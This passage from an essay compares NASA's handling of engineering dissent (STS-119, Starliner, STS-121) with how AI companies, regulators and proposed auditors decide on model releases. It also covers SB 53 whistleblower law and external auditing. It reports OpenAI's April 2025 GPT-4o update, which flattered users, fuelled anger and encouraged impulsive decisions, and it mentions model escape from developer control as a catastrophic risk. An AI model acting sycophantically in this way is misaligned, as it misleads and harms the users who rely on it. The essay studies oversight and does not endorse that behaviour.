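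The second review, on 20 February, lasted almost fourteen hours. The shuttle programme recommended that NASA accept the risks and fly with the valves already installed, according to NASASpaceflight's *STS-119* (2009), but several participants had come intending to put their dissent on record. Test results were still arriving during the meeting. Gene Grush took a phone call and had to tell more than a hundred people in the room that one test team had fired particles that were too soft. The results had looked good, but they did not show what a real fragment would do.

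Managers wanted to launch Discovery before mid-March 2009, to stay clear of a Russian flight to the space station on the 26th. Towards the end of the flight readiness review, Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired it, described how a delay would affect the station and the shuttle schedule. A few people took this as pressure to say yes, and others as useful context. He then gave the groups forty minutes to confer, somewhat longer than Thiokol's caucus before the Challenger launch. In 2009, though, the engineering and safety organisations gave their own answers in the poll afterwards. They and some of the center directors said no, and NASA delayed the launch.

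The doubters then got the evidence they had asked for. Engineers had been unable to find small cracks in a poppet without polishing it, which invalidated its certification. They had dismissed using electric currents to detect flaws because the probe was too big for the valve. Charles Bryson, an engineer at Marshall, tried it anyway, colleagues from Johnson brought better equipment, and together they developed a way to screen unpolished poppets. Other work suggested that flaws too small for the probe to find would not grow enough in a single flight to cause a break. Technicians took out Discovery's valves, and NASA's *Discovery flow control valves to be replaced on pad* (2009) announced that they would install ones that had flown fewer times. *PRCB boosts FRR opportunity to approve March launch for STS-119* (Bergin, 2009) reported that by early March managers were confident that the replacements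 had no cracks.

The third review, on 6 March, ended in a "go", and Discovery launched on 15 March, 24 days later than planned. An unrelated leak caused the last four days of the delay.

Kohut and Cohen wrote for NASA's own magazine, which naturally prefers stories of NASA's reviews working. But NASASpaceflight quoted the recommendation to fly from the programme's own presentation to the second review, so the doubters did prevail over the programme. They had two advantages over Boisjoly. They did not have to show that the valve was dangerous, and they had time to say which tests would satisfy them. Even so, they could not count on winning, since NASA had launched a shuttle in 2006 despite "no-go" votes.

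### Starliner: three months of argument

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024. The test flight should have lasted about eight days. Five of the capsule's thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time it could not move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA then had to choose between bringing the astronauts home in Starliner and keeping them on the station until a SpaceX capsule could collect them the following year.

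Boeing declared its confidence in Starliner on 2 August. Engineers had found that a Teflon part in the thrusters swelled when hot and blocked the propellant, but they could not predict how much use would cause this. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's Commercial Crew Program, later told reporters that "the teams were very split" (Inverse, 2024).

NASA (2024) said that any formal dissents would be presented at the flight readiness review for the return, held on 24 August. Every NASA organisation polled wanted the capsule to return without a crew, although Stich and the review's chairman, Ken Bowersox, called the decision very close, according to SpaceNews. NASA (2024) cited "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" as the reason. The experts' failure to agree was thus itself a reason not to put people on board, which is nearly the opposite of what happened in January 1986.

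Starliner landed safely in New Mexico in September. One thruster on the crew module failed during the descent, leaving a single backup whose loss would have killed anyone on board. The failure was a reminder of how little NASA knew about the vehicle, but it doesn't prove the doubters right. The argument had been about different thrusters, on the service module, and those worked well enough to bring the capsule home.

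The public account at the time was reassuring. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reported that Russ DeLoach, NASA's head of safety, said he was focused on "combating organizational silence". Officials dismissed rumours of formal dissents, saying NASA had not yet made a decision to dissent from. Stich said he would not describe the decisive discussion as a "yelling screaming kind of meeting".

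NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, was much less flattering. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that the investigators relied on 66 interviews for their findings on the organisation. Several people volunteered complaints about how others had behaved. "There was yelling in meetings," one said, and another called it probably the ugliest environment they had been in. The two accounts don't completely contradict each other, because a passage of the investigation quoted by the Reuters reporter Joey Roulette places the worst meetings early in the mission, while Stich was talking about the end of it.

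The findings on dissent are harder to reconcile with what officials said in 2024. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces many of them. Leaders at Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program kept signalling that they were ready to undock, and many people thought those leaders had decided before hearing every view. One interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Even the technical authorities, whose job is to give an independent view, felt that managers undervalued or ignored them. Senior officials had to step in to ensure more analysis was done before the decision. Some interviewees also felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Engineers had made the same complaint after Challenger and Columbia.

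So NASA reached a cautious decision even though its process discouraged caution, and its formal dissent procedure seems to have played little part. This was partly because of the argument that nobody could dissent before a decision had been made. But NASA's own rules allow a technical authority to dissent formally from a *proposed* action, and managers who kept saying they were ready to undock had arguably proposed one. It was also unclear who would decide. SpaceQ (2026) reports that the investigation found overlapping roles among the Commercial Crew Program, the station programme and Boeing. A right to appeal two levels up is less useful if people can't agree on whose decision they are appealing against. Charles Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, thought that formally declaring a mishap or a close call soon after docking would have made it far clearer whose decision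 it was. NASA did not do so, and Isaacman (2026) wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman* that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced that choice.

The doubters were also lucky that another spacecraft could bring the crew home and that the astronauts could wait on the station while the argument went on. A unanimous final poll in late August is no evidence that people had felt free to object in June.

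### The update that felt "slightly off"

An AI developer has also overruled an objection that reached its decision-makers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how this happened.

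Before a release, the company ran automated tests and had experienced staff talk to the model at length, which it called "vibe checks". It then gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of everyone else (an A/B test). The update's automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

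OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the fault was obvious, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test "overrule those vibe checks".

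The case for the release was weaker than it looked, because people like flattery. The update was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped to make the model sycophantic. The company then judged the result partly by an A/B test of whether users liked it. An invented example shows why that test was weak evidence. If one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers have a bad feeling about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones, an update that gives them a bad feeling has a 25 per cent chance of being faulty. If 90 per cent of sound updates but only 30 per cent of faulty ones pass the A/B test, a pass lowers that chance to 10 per cent. But if the fault is flattery, faulty updates pass at least as often as sound ones, so the chance stays at 25 per cent or rises.

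OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, so the uneasy testers could not point to a written requirement that the model had failed. Boisjoly's side had the same problem. Mulloy pointed out that the launch commit criteria set no limit on joint temperature. But the testers had a far weaker case than Boisjoly. They had no evidence comparable to his blackened grease and rubber tests, and OpenAI does not say that any of them advised against the release.

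Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. That goes further than most companies would. OpenAI did not say how strong the evidence must be or who decides.

### If every objection could stop a release

There are good reasons not to let any one person block a decision. If twenty people review each release and each independently objects to 5 per cent of sound ones, at least one person will object to 64 per cent of sound releases. Managers who have to halt a release for every objection will soon look for reviewers who don't object, or stop asking for reviewers' views. Delaying a useful product also harms the people it would have helped, and someone who dislikes a project for unrelated reasons could use a veto to kill it.

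At NASA, a dissent forces a more senior person to make and sign the decision, but does not block anything by itself. This works if the senior person has time to think and has no stronger reason to launch than the manager below them has, but neither condition is certain.

Taking an objection without numbers to a more senior manager is not enough, since a senior manager can dismiss "it feels off" as easily as a junior one can. STS-119 suggests investigating the objection. The engineers there could not estimate the probability that another valve would break, but the chairman still took their concern seriously. People worked out what they needed to know and found ways to learn most of it in a few weeks. OpenAI could have spent a day or two asking its testers which conversations had bothered them, then checked whether the new model agreed with users too readily. This might have found nothing,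 but it would only have briefly delayed an update that few people were waiting for.

How long a company waits to resolve an objection should also depend on whether it can reverse the release. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days, so trying the update on the public was much less reckless than launching a shuttle, though anyone who acted on its bad advice that weekend still faced the consequences. NASA's rule that managers may go ahead while a dispute is pending suits releases that can be reversed, but not the publication of a model's weights, which nobody can recall.

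### Reporting channels and the law

At some AI companies, written objections can reach people above the executives who approve a release. Anthropic sends its staff's criticisms of each Risk Report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the company can release a model between reports, and the board gets the criticism after the executives have decided.

Employees whose objections are overruled may want to make them public, and in 2024 that was risky at OpenAI. In May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although the shares were most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then apologised, said it had never taken back anyone's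 vested shares, and released most former staff from the promise. In June, a group of current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. In July, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said it would not enforce them.

California then wrote part of this into law. SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If an employee shows that her report contributed to a demotion, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted her anyway. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.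 The table compares that channel, as described in the law's text on FindLaw, with NASA's procedure.

| | NASA formal dissent | Anonymous channel under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any decision that deserves senior review | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's rules for frontier AI |
| What the dissenter gets | A written decision and a right of appeal | A monthly update on the investigation |
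| Who else hears of it | Managers at least two levels up | Officers and directors, at least once a quarter |
| Effect on the decision | A more senior manager must decide | None required |

A channel that takes objections to directors once a quarter is too slow for a release decision. OpenAI, for example, released and withdrew the GPT-4o update in less than a week.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* welcomes the law but finds many gaps. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and if it arises in certain ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee uneasy about a flattering chatbot would get no protection under that heading. Challenger killed seven people, so an employee who foresaw an accident of that size would not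 qualify on deaths alone either. All employees can report breaches of the law, including false statements by a company about its safety framework, but only those responsible for handling critical safety incidents have protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and it is unclear who belongs to that group.

Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models. Early drafts covered them, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Thiokol engineers who objected were all employees of a NASA contractor, so a closer parallel to an outside tester would be someone Thiokol had hired for a few months to examine the seals.

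The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages. Ganz and Koch are more hopeful, arguing in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that when regulators take whistleblowers seriously, companies improve their internal channels too, and fewer employees need to go outside the company. Even then, the law protects employees who object but does little to ensure that their objections are addressed. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

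### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

Thiokol sidelined two of its engineers for talking to investigators. In February 1986 McDonald interrupted a closed hearing of the Rogers Commission to say that the company had at first advised against the launch, and Boisjoly gave the Commission his memos. Thiokol then removed McDonald from his post and kept Boisjoly away from NASA and the work on the new joint. When the commissioners learned of this, they criticised the company in public, and members of Congress threatened its contracts. After that, Thiokol put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, and he stayed at the company until he retired in 2001.

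Colleagues and neighbours who feared for their jobs shunned Boisjoly, he became ill with stress, and he left Thiokol within a year of the accident. He sued the company without success and spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics. A law like SB 53 might have helped with the reassignment, but it could not have stopped people from shunning him. An anonymous channel would also have been little use to him, because so few people knew the seals as well as he did that any manager could have guessed who raised the objection.

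Both men suffered for what they said after the accident. The night before the launch, Thiokol had no need to punish anyone, because when McDonald refused to sign the launch recommendation, Kilminster could sign it instead.

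## Independent authority: who can say no

Accident boards tend to respond to cases like McDonald's by asking for someone "independent", a word that can mean four different things:

- an independent reporting line, so that the manager of a project does not control the career of the person who checks it;
- independent money, so that the project cannot cut the budget for the checking;
- independent information, so that the checker can get data and run tests without relying on the project's own account;
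- the power to stop a launch unless somebody higher up overrules the objection.

An organisation can give reviewers the power to stop a launch, independence from the project, or the expertise to judge the risk without giving them all three. Mulloy had the power to stop a launch, but he ran the booster project and waived his own launch constraint six times. After 1986 the head of NASA's safety office reported to the Administrator, but the centers' safety offices still got most of their money from the activities they checked. Columbia's Debris Assessment Team had the expertise to judge the damage but could not get a photograph of it.

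### NASA's answer to the Columbia board

The Columbia board had recommended a technical authority, which NASA at first gave to individuals. The chief engineer issued "technical warrants" to proven experts, some for a system such as the orbiter and others for an engineering discipline across the agency. Warrant holders approved the standards in their fields and any exceptions to them. They did not report to programme managers, and they charged their time to a headquarters fund. On questions of human safety they had the same authority as programme managers, and headquarters settled disagreements between the two.

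The warrants lasted about a year. In 2006 Michael Griffin, the new Administrator, moved the authority into the centers' existing engineering departments. He also split the certification of a flight into three parts. The technical authority certifies that the requirements, if met, make the flight safe. The program manager certifies that the vehicle meets them, and the safety office certifies that the manager has complied.

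Griffin's version gave the authority to the departments that did the engineering work, but it relied on every center to apply it properly. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2007* (2008) accepted the change but found the results uneven. Staff at the Glenn center understood the new arrangement, while those at Dryden seemed unsure how to carry it out. The panel, which advises NASA from outside, also wanted the programme-level safety authority to assess whether managers had described a risk properly and to advise on whether it was acceptable, since a vehicle can meet every requirement and still carry an unacceptable risk.

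NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, which explains the 2007 rules, states that who decides on a waiver depends on who set the requirement. One of its examples is a pressure tank. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agency requires a tank to withstand 1.5 times its working pressure, and a project team chooses a factor of 2 because it distrusts a new material. The team may later lower the factor to 1.5 on its own, but it needs the technical authority's approval to go down to 1.4. The authority's answer binds the project manager, who can accept it, withdraw the request or appeal, if necessary as far as the Administrator. A separate NASA standard gives the safety office authority over waivers of agency-wide safety requirements.

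Under these rules Mulloy could not have waived an agency requirement for his own boosters. But the rules would not have helped much on the night before Challenger's launch, because control over waivers protects a crew only from dangers that a requirement already covers, and no launch commit criterion covered the temperature of the joints.

NASA has since considered weakening the system. In 2018 an internal team reviewed whether the agency still met the intent of the Columbia board's report. According to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), the original recommendation was to narrow the scope of formal technical authority, but after hearing comments, senior managers kept both the scope and the independent funding. In its December 2024 programme rules, NASA (2024) still calls the separation of programmes from engineering and safety the cornerstone of its governance. The rules allow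 the technical authorities to be funded from the programme side, provided that the money reaches the centers in a way nobody can use to influence them. Whether this funding is independent depends on who can cut it, which is hard to judge from outside.

The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, founded after the Columbia accident, mainly provides independent information. SpaceNews reported that Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's Administrator, promised it would have "direct operational influence on any agency mission". An early NASA plan gave the center its own engineering chain of command for commissioning reviews and tests, with money from the safety office. Any employee could also take a concern to the center.

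Ralph Roe, who has led the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, worked in the shuttle programme before Columbia was lost. He told Federal News Network that the real opportunity to prevent the accident was the foam strike on STS-112, which an independent group could have looked at with fresh eyes. His view is plausible, because the project responsible for the tank had also made the case for flying again. But the center was meant to choose its work by formally assessing risk, and in October 2002 the headquarters safety office thought the foam had a 99 per cent chance of staying on. If the center had existed then and used that figure, it might have looked at something else.

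### STS-121: two votes against a launch

In 2006 the Administrator overruled both his chief engineer and his chief safety officer, again in a dispute about foam. On the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, a one-pound piece had come off the tank's PAL ramp, and NASA then removed the ramp. The tank still had 37 smaller ice/frost ramps, which are pieces of foam over the brackets that hold pipes and cables to it. The largest piece known to have come off one weighed about a tenth of a pound. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that computer models allowed for pieces of up to 0.2 pounds, which could destroy the orbiter if they hit the worst place at the worst moment. A new ramp design had failed in wind tunnel testing.

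The shuttle programme rated the hazard "probable" and "catastrophic", which made STS-121 the first shuttle flight with a risk formally classed as unacceptable. Wayne Hale, by then the programme manager, thought he could not accept such a risk alone and referred it to his superiors.

The flight readiness review took two days and ended on 17 June 2006. Bill Gerstenmaier polled the board, and everyone was "go" except Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quoted a propulsion group lower in the organization, with members from three NASA centers, which also called the risk unacceptable and wrote that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program". Griffin decided to launch despite these objections.

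Scolese and O'Connor both signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness but crossed out the printed words of agreement above their signatures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the vehicle, but that he would not appeal because the crew could stay on the space station. O'Connor wrote something similar, and told reporters that he had voted no partly to make sure the decision reached the Administrator. A dissent would normally have led to another review at a higher level, but Griffin, the Administrator, was already in the room and accepted the risk there.

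Griffin explained his reasons in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). He thought foam from the tank might make it unsafe to come home, but he did not think it could stop the shuttle from reaching orbit. The astronauts could inspect the damage and try to repair it, or wait on the station, which could support them for about 82 days. NASA expected that Atlantis could launch to fetch them on 21 August, 51 days after the planned launch of STS-121. Griffin also wanted to finish the station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and he said that if he waited now, NASA might have to fly six missions in the last year.

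His argument from the shuttle's record was weaker. He doubted that a catastrophic strike was "probable", because in 114 flights the ramps had never destroyed a shuttle. According to Harwood, the label meant probable over about 100 flights. If the chance over 100 flights was 50 per cent, the shuttle would still have had a 45 per cent chance of completing 114 flights without a catastrophic strike. Gerstenmaier had a better argument, which was that the ramps had shed less foam in flight than engineers would expect from the cracks under it, but he admitted that nobody knew why.

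The rescue plan also had a flaw. O'Connor conceded that NASA would not have time to change the ramps on the rescue shuttle's tank, so if the ramps had stranded the first crew, managers would have had to launch a second crew with the same design.

The 2006 decision showed the system working, but also an authority without a veto. In 1986 Moore and Aldrich had not heard about Thiokol's objections. In 2006 the objectors, O'Connor and Scolese, used their independent reporting lines and good information, and the Administrator listened to them for two days. They recorded their disagreement above their signatures and explained it to the press. In a joint statement, they said the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open" (NASA, 2006).

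The safety and engineering offices had no power to stop the launch. Griffin told reporters that they had to say exactly what they thought, "but all of that is advice," and that NASA would not need an Administrator if everyone had to agree. He was right that somebody has to decide when experts differ, but he was also responsible for finishing the station by 2010, and he openly gave the schedule as one of his reasons for launching.

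The binding power that the Columbia board had asked for covered waivers, and Gerstenmaier agreed with a reporter that this flight involved none, so that power played no part. NASA treated the ramps as a risk that the Administrator could accept.

Discovery lifted off on 4 July. Satellite Today's *Shuttle Discovery Launch Doesn't Resolve All Problems* (2006) said that NASA's leaders had won their gamble, and NASA (2007) recorded a safe landing on 17 July. The case is a mild test of the system because the two objectors feared for the vehicle, not the crew. It does not show what would happen if the head of safety expected astronauts to die and the Administrator disagreed. Griffin said that without the station he would have had to think harder, and that he did not know what he would have decided.

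### Who can stop an AI release

Bodies inside AI companies, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, have access to a lot of information, but they work for the executives who make the final decision. Several outside organisations have some of what an independent authority needs. The last row of the table describes a proposal that nobody has yet put fully into practice.

| | Access | Who pays | What becomes public | Power over a release |
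|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | What a developer agrees to show | Mainly donors | Its reviews, sometimes subject to the developer's veto | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | British taxpayers | Some findings | None |
| EU, under the AI Act and its code of practice | Developers' risk reports; the European Commission can demand more | European taxpayers | Summaries by developers, where needed | No approval in advance; the Commission can act against a model on the market |
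| California, under SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | State taxpayers | Developers' frameworks and a report on each new frontier model | No approval in advance; fines |
| Proposed frontier AI auditors | Confidential records, model internals and staff | Unsettled | Summaries or redacted reports | None |

METR has independent funding and its own reporting line, but it depends on developers for information. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's October 2026 review. Many other outside assessors see less. Most use only public information and products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When developers do share their records, they usually set the terms in private contracts and can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes. An evaluator who displeases a company may therefore lose the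 access needed for a useful evaluation.

A government institute does not need a developer's money, and its staff answer to ministers. The UK AI Security Institute showed its independence by reporting what Claude Mythos 5 had done online, but it is a research body, not a regulator.

The US government has come closer to having a veto, through the testing requirement that Toner described and the directives that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily. A government can therefore take a model away from its users, but unlike an engineer's "no-go", its decision may be based on reasons that no test result would explain.

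The European Union has the clearest legal power. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes how they can fulfil them. A developer that signs the code promises to send the EU's AI Office a risk report, normally before release, and in many cases to let independent evaluators test the model. From August 2026, the Act as adopted lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. The developer still decides when to release a model, and the Commission has no equivalent of a vote in NASA's go/no-go poll before launch.

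California relies more on disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with billions in revenue, that fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a release. The law also lets developers write their own frameworks, so the state mostly enforces promises the companies chose to make.

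### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to check whether developers' safety and security claims are true, and whether their practices meet the relevant standards. An auditor would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. This would include tests like those that went wrong in summer 2026. At Marshall in 1985, an outsider with the same access could have noticed Mulloy's repeated waivers.

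The proposal describes four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best that current practice achieves, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues admit that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when they stopped being true, for example after a change to the model. NASA had no such rule for the O-rings, and managers went on citing old justifications in new conditions.

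Payment is the weak point, because an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be agreeable. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay. Meanwhile, they want auditors to disclose financial ties, contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people to wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want a separate body to supervise auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Some of these researchers work for organisations that might sell or use such audits, which is a reason to read their case with care, but they also know best what developers currently refuse to show.

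The proposal's summary gives auditors no power to block a release. It relies on others to react to a bad audit. For example, an insurer might refuse cover, or a government department might not buy the model. This could work on a company that needs those customers, but it would do little about a model the company keeps for its own use.

### Should an outsider have a veto?

Developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best, and an outside body with a veto but too few experts might block safe models and pass dangerous ones. NASA faced a similar problem when Griffin moved technical authority back to the departments that did the engineering. But an outside reviewer can check whether the evidence meets a written standard, and refuse approval if it does not, without repeating the developer's work. At the STS-119 review in 2009, the engineers who said no could not calculate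 the danger from the valve, but they could say which evidence was missing.

A veto also delays releases. Anthropic released new flagship models in June, September and November 2026, and a six-week outside review of each would have taken up about half the usual gap. Reviewers may also be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely for a useful product that arrives late. Griffin made a similar point about Scolese and O'Connor, whose job did not include worrying about the schedule four years ahead. Giving auditors continuous access would shorten the wait, since they could start work while the company was still training the model. A law could also set a deadline and limit the veto to models above a stated level of capability. Losing ground to rivals is less of a concern if the same authority covers all of them. A public regulator can hold every developer in its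 market to one rule, but it cannot bind a developer that operates elsewhere.

Requiring a second signature may also make the first signer less careful. The Columbia board made this complaint about NASA's readiness certificate, and a company with an official clearance might feel less responsible for what its model does. Griffin's three-part certification partly addresses this, because each signatory vouches for something different. A law could similarly let an outsider forbid a release while leaving the developer liable for any release that goes ahead, though people would probably still treat the outsider's silence as approval.

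An oversight body that depends on an industry for access, fees or future jobs is in serious danger of capture, which means it comes to serve the industry it oversees. A captured body with a veto may be worse than no body at all, since its approval reassures people who would otherwise have asked questions. Separate funding, waiting periods before staff can take industry jobs, and published reasons for each decision all reduce the danger. But the danger comes from money and reporting lines rather than from the veto, and an adviser without a veto is just as easy to capture.

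NASA has never given an outsider a general veto, so its history offers little support for one. It gave its technical authorities the narrower power to make binding decisions on exceptions to requirements that the programme did not write and cannot change. An AI developer could accept the same arrangement for its safety framework without letting an outsider decide on every release. But a company that can change its own requirements will seldom need to ask for a waiver, and in 2026 Anthropic twice rewrote its threshold for automated research while its models were approaching it.
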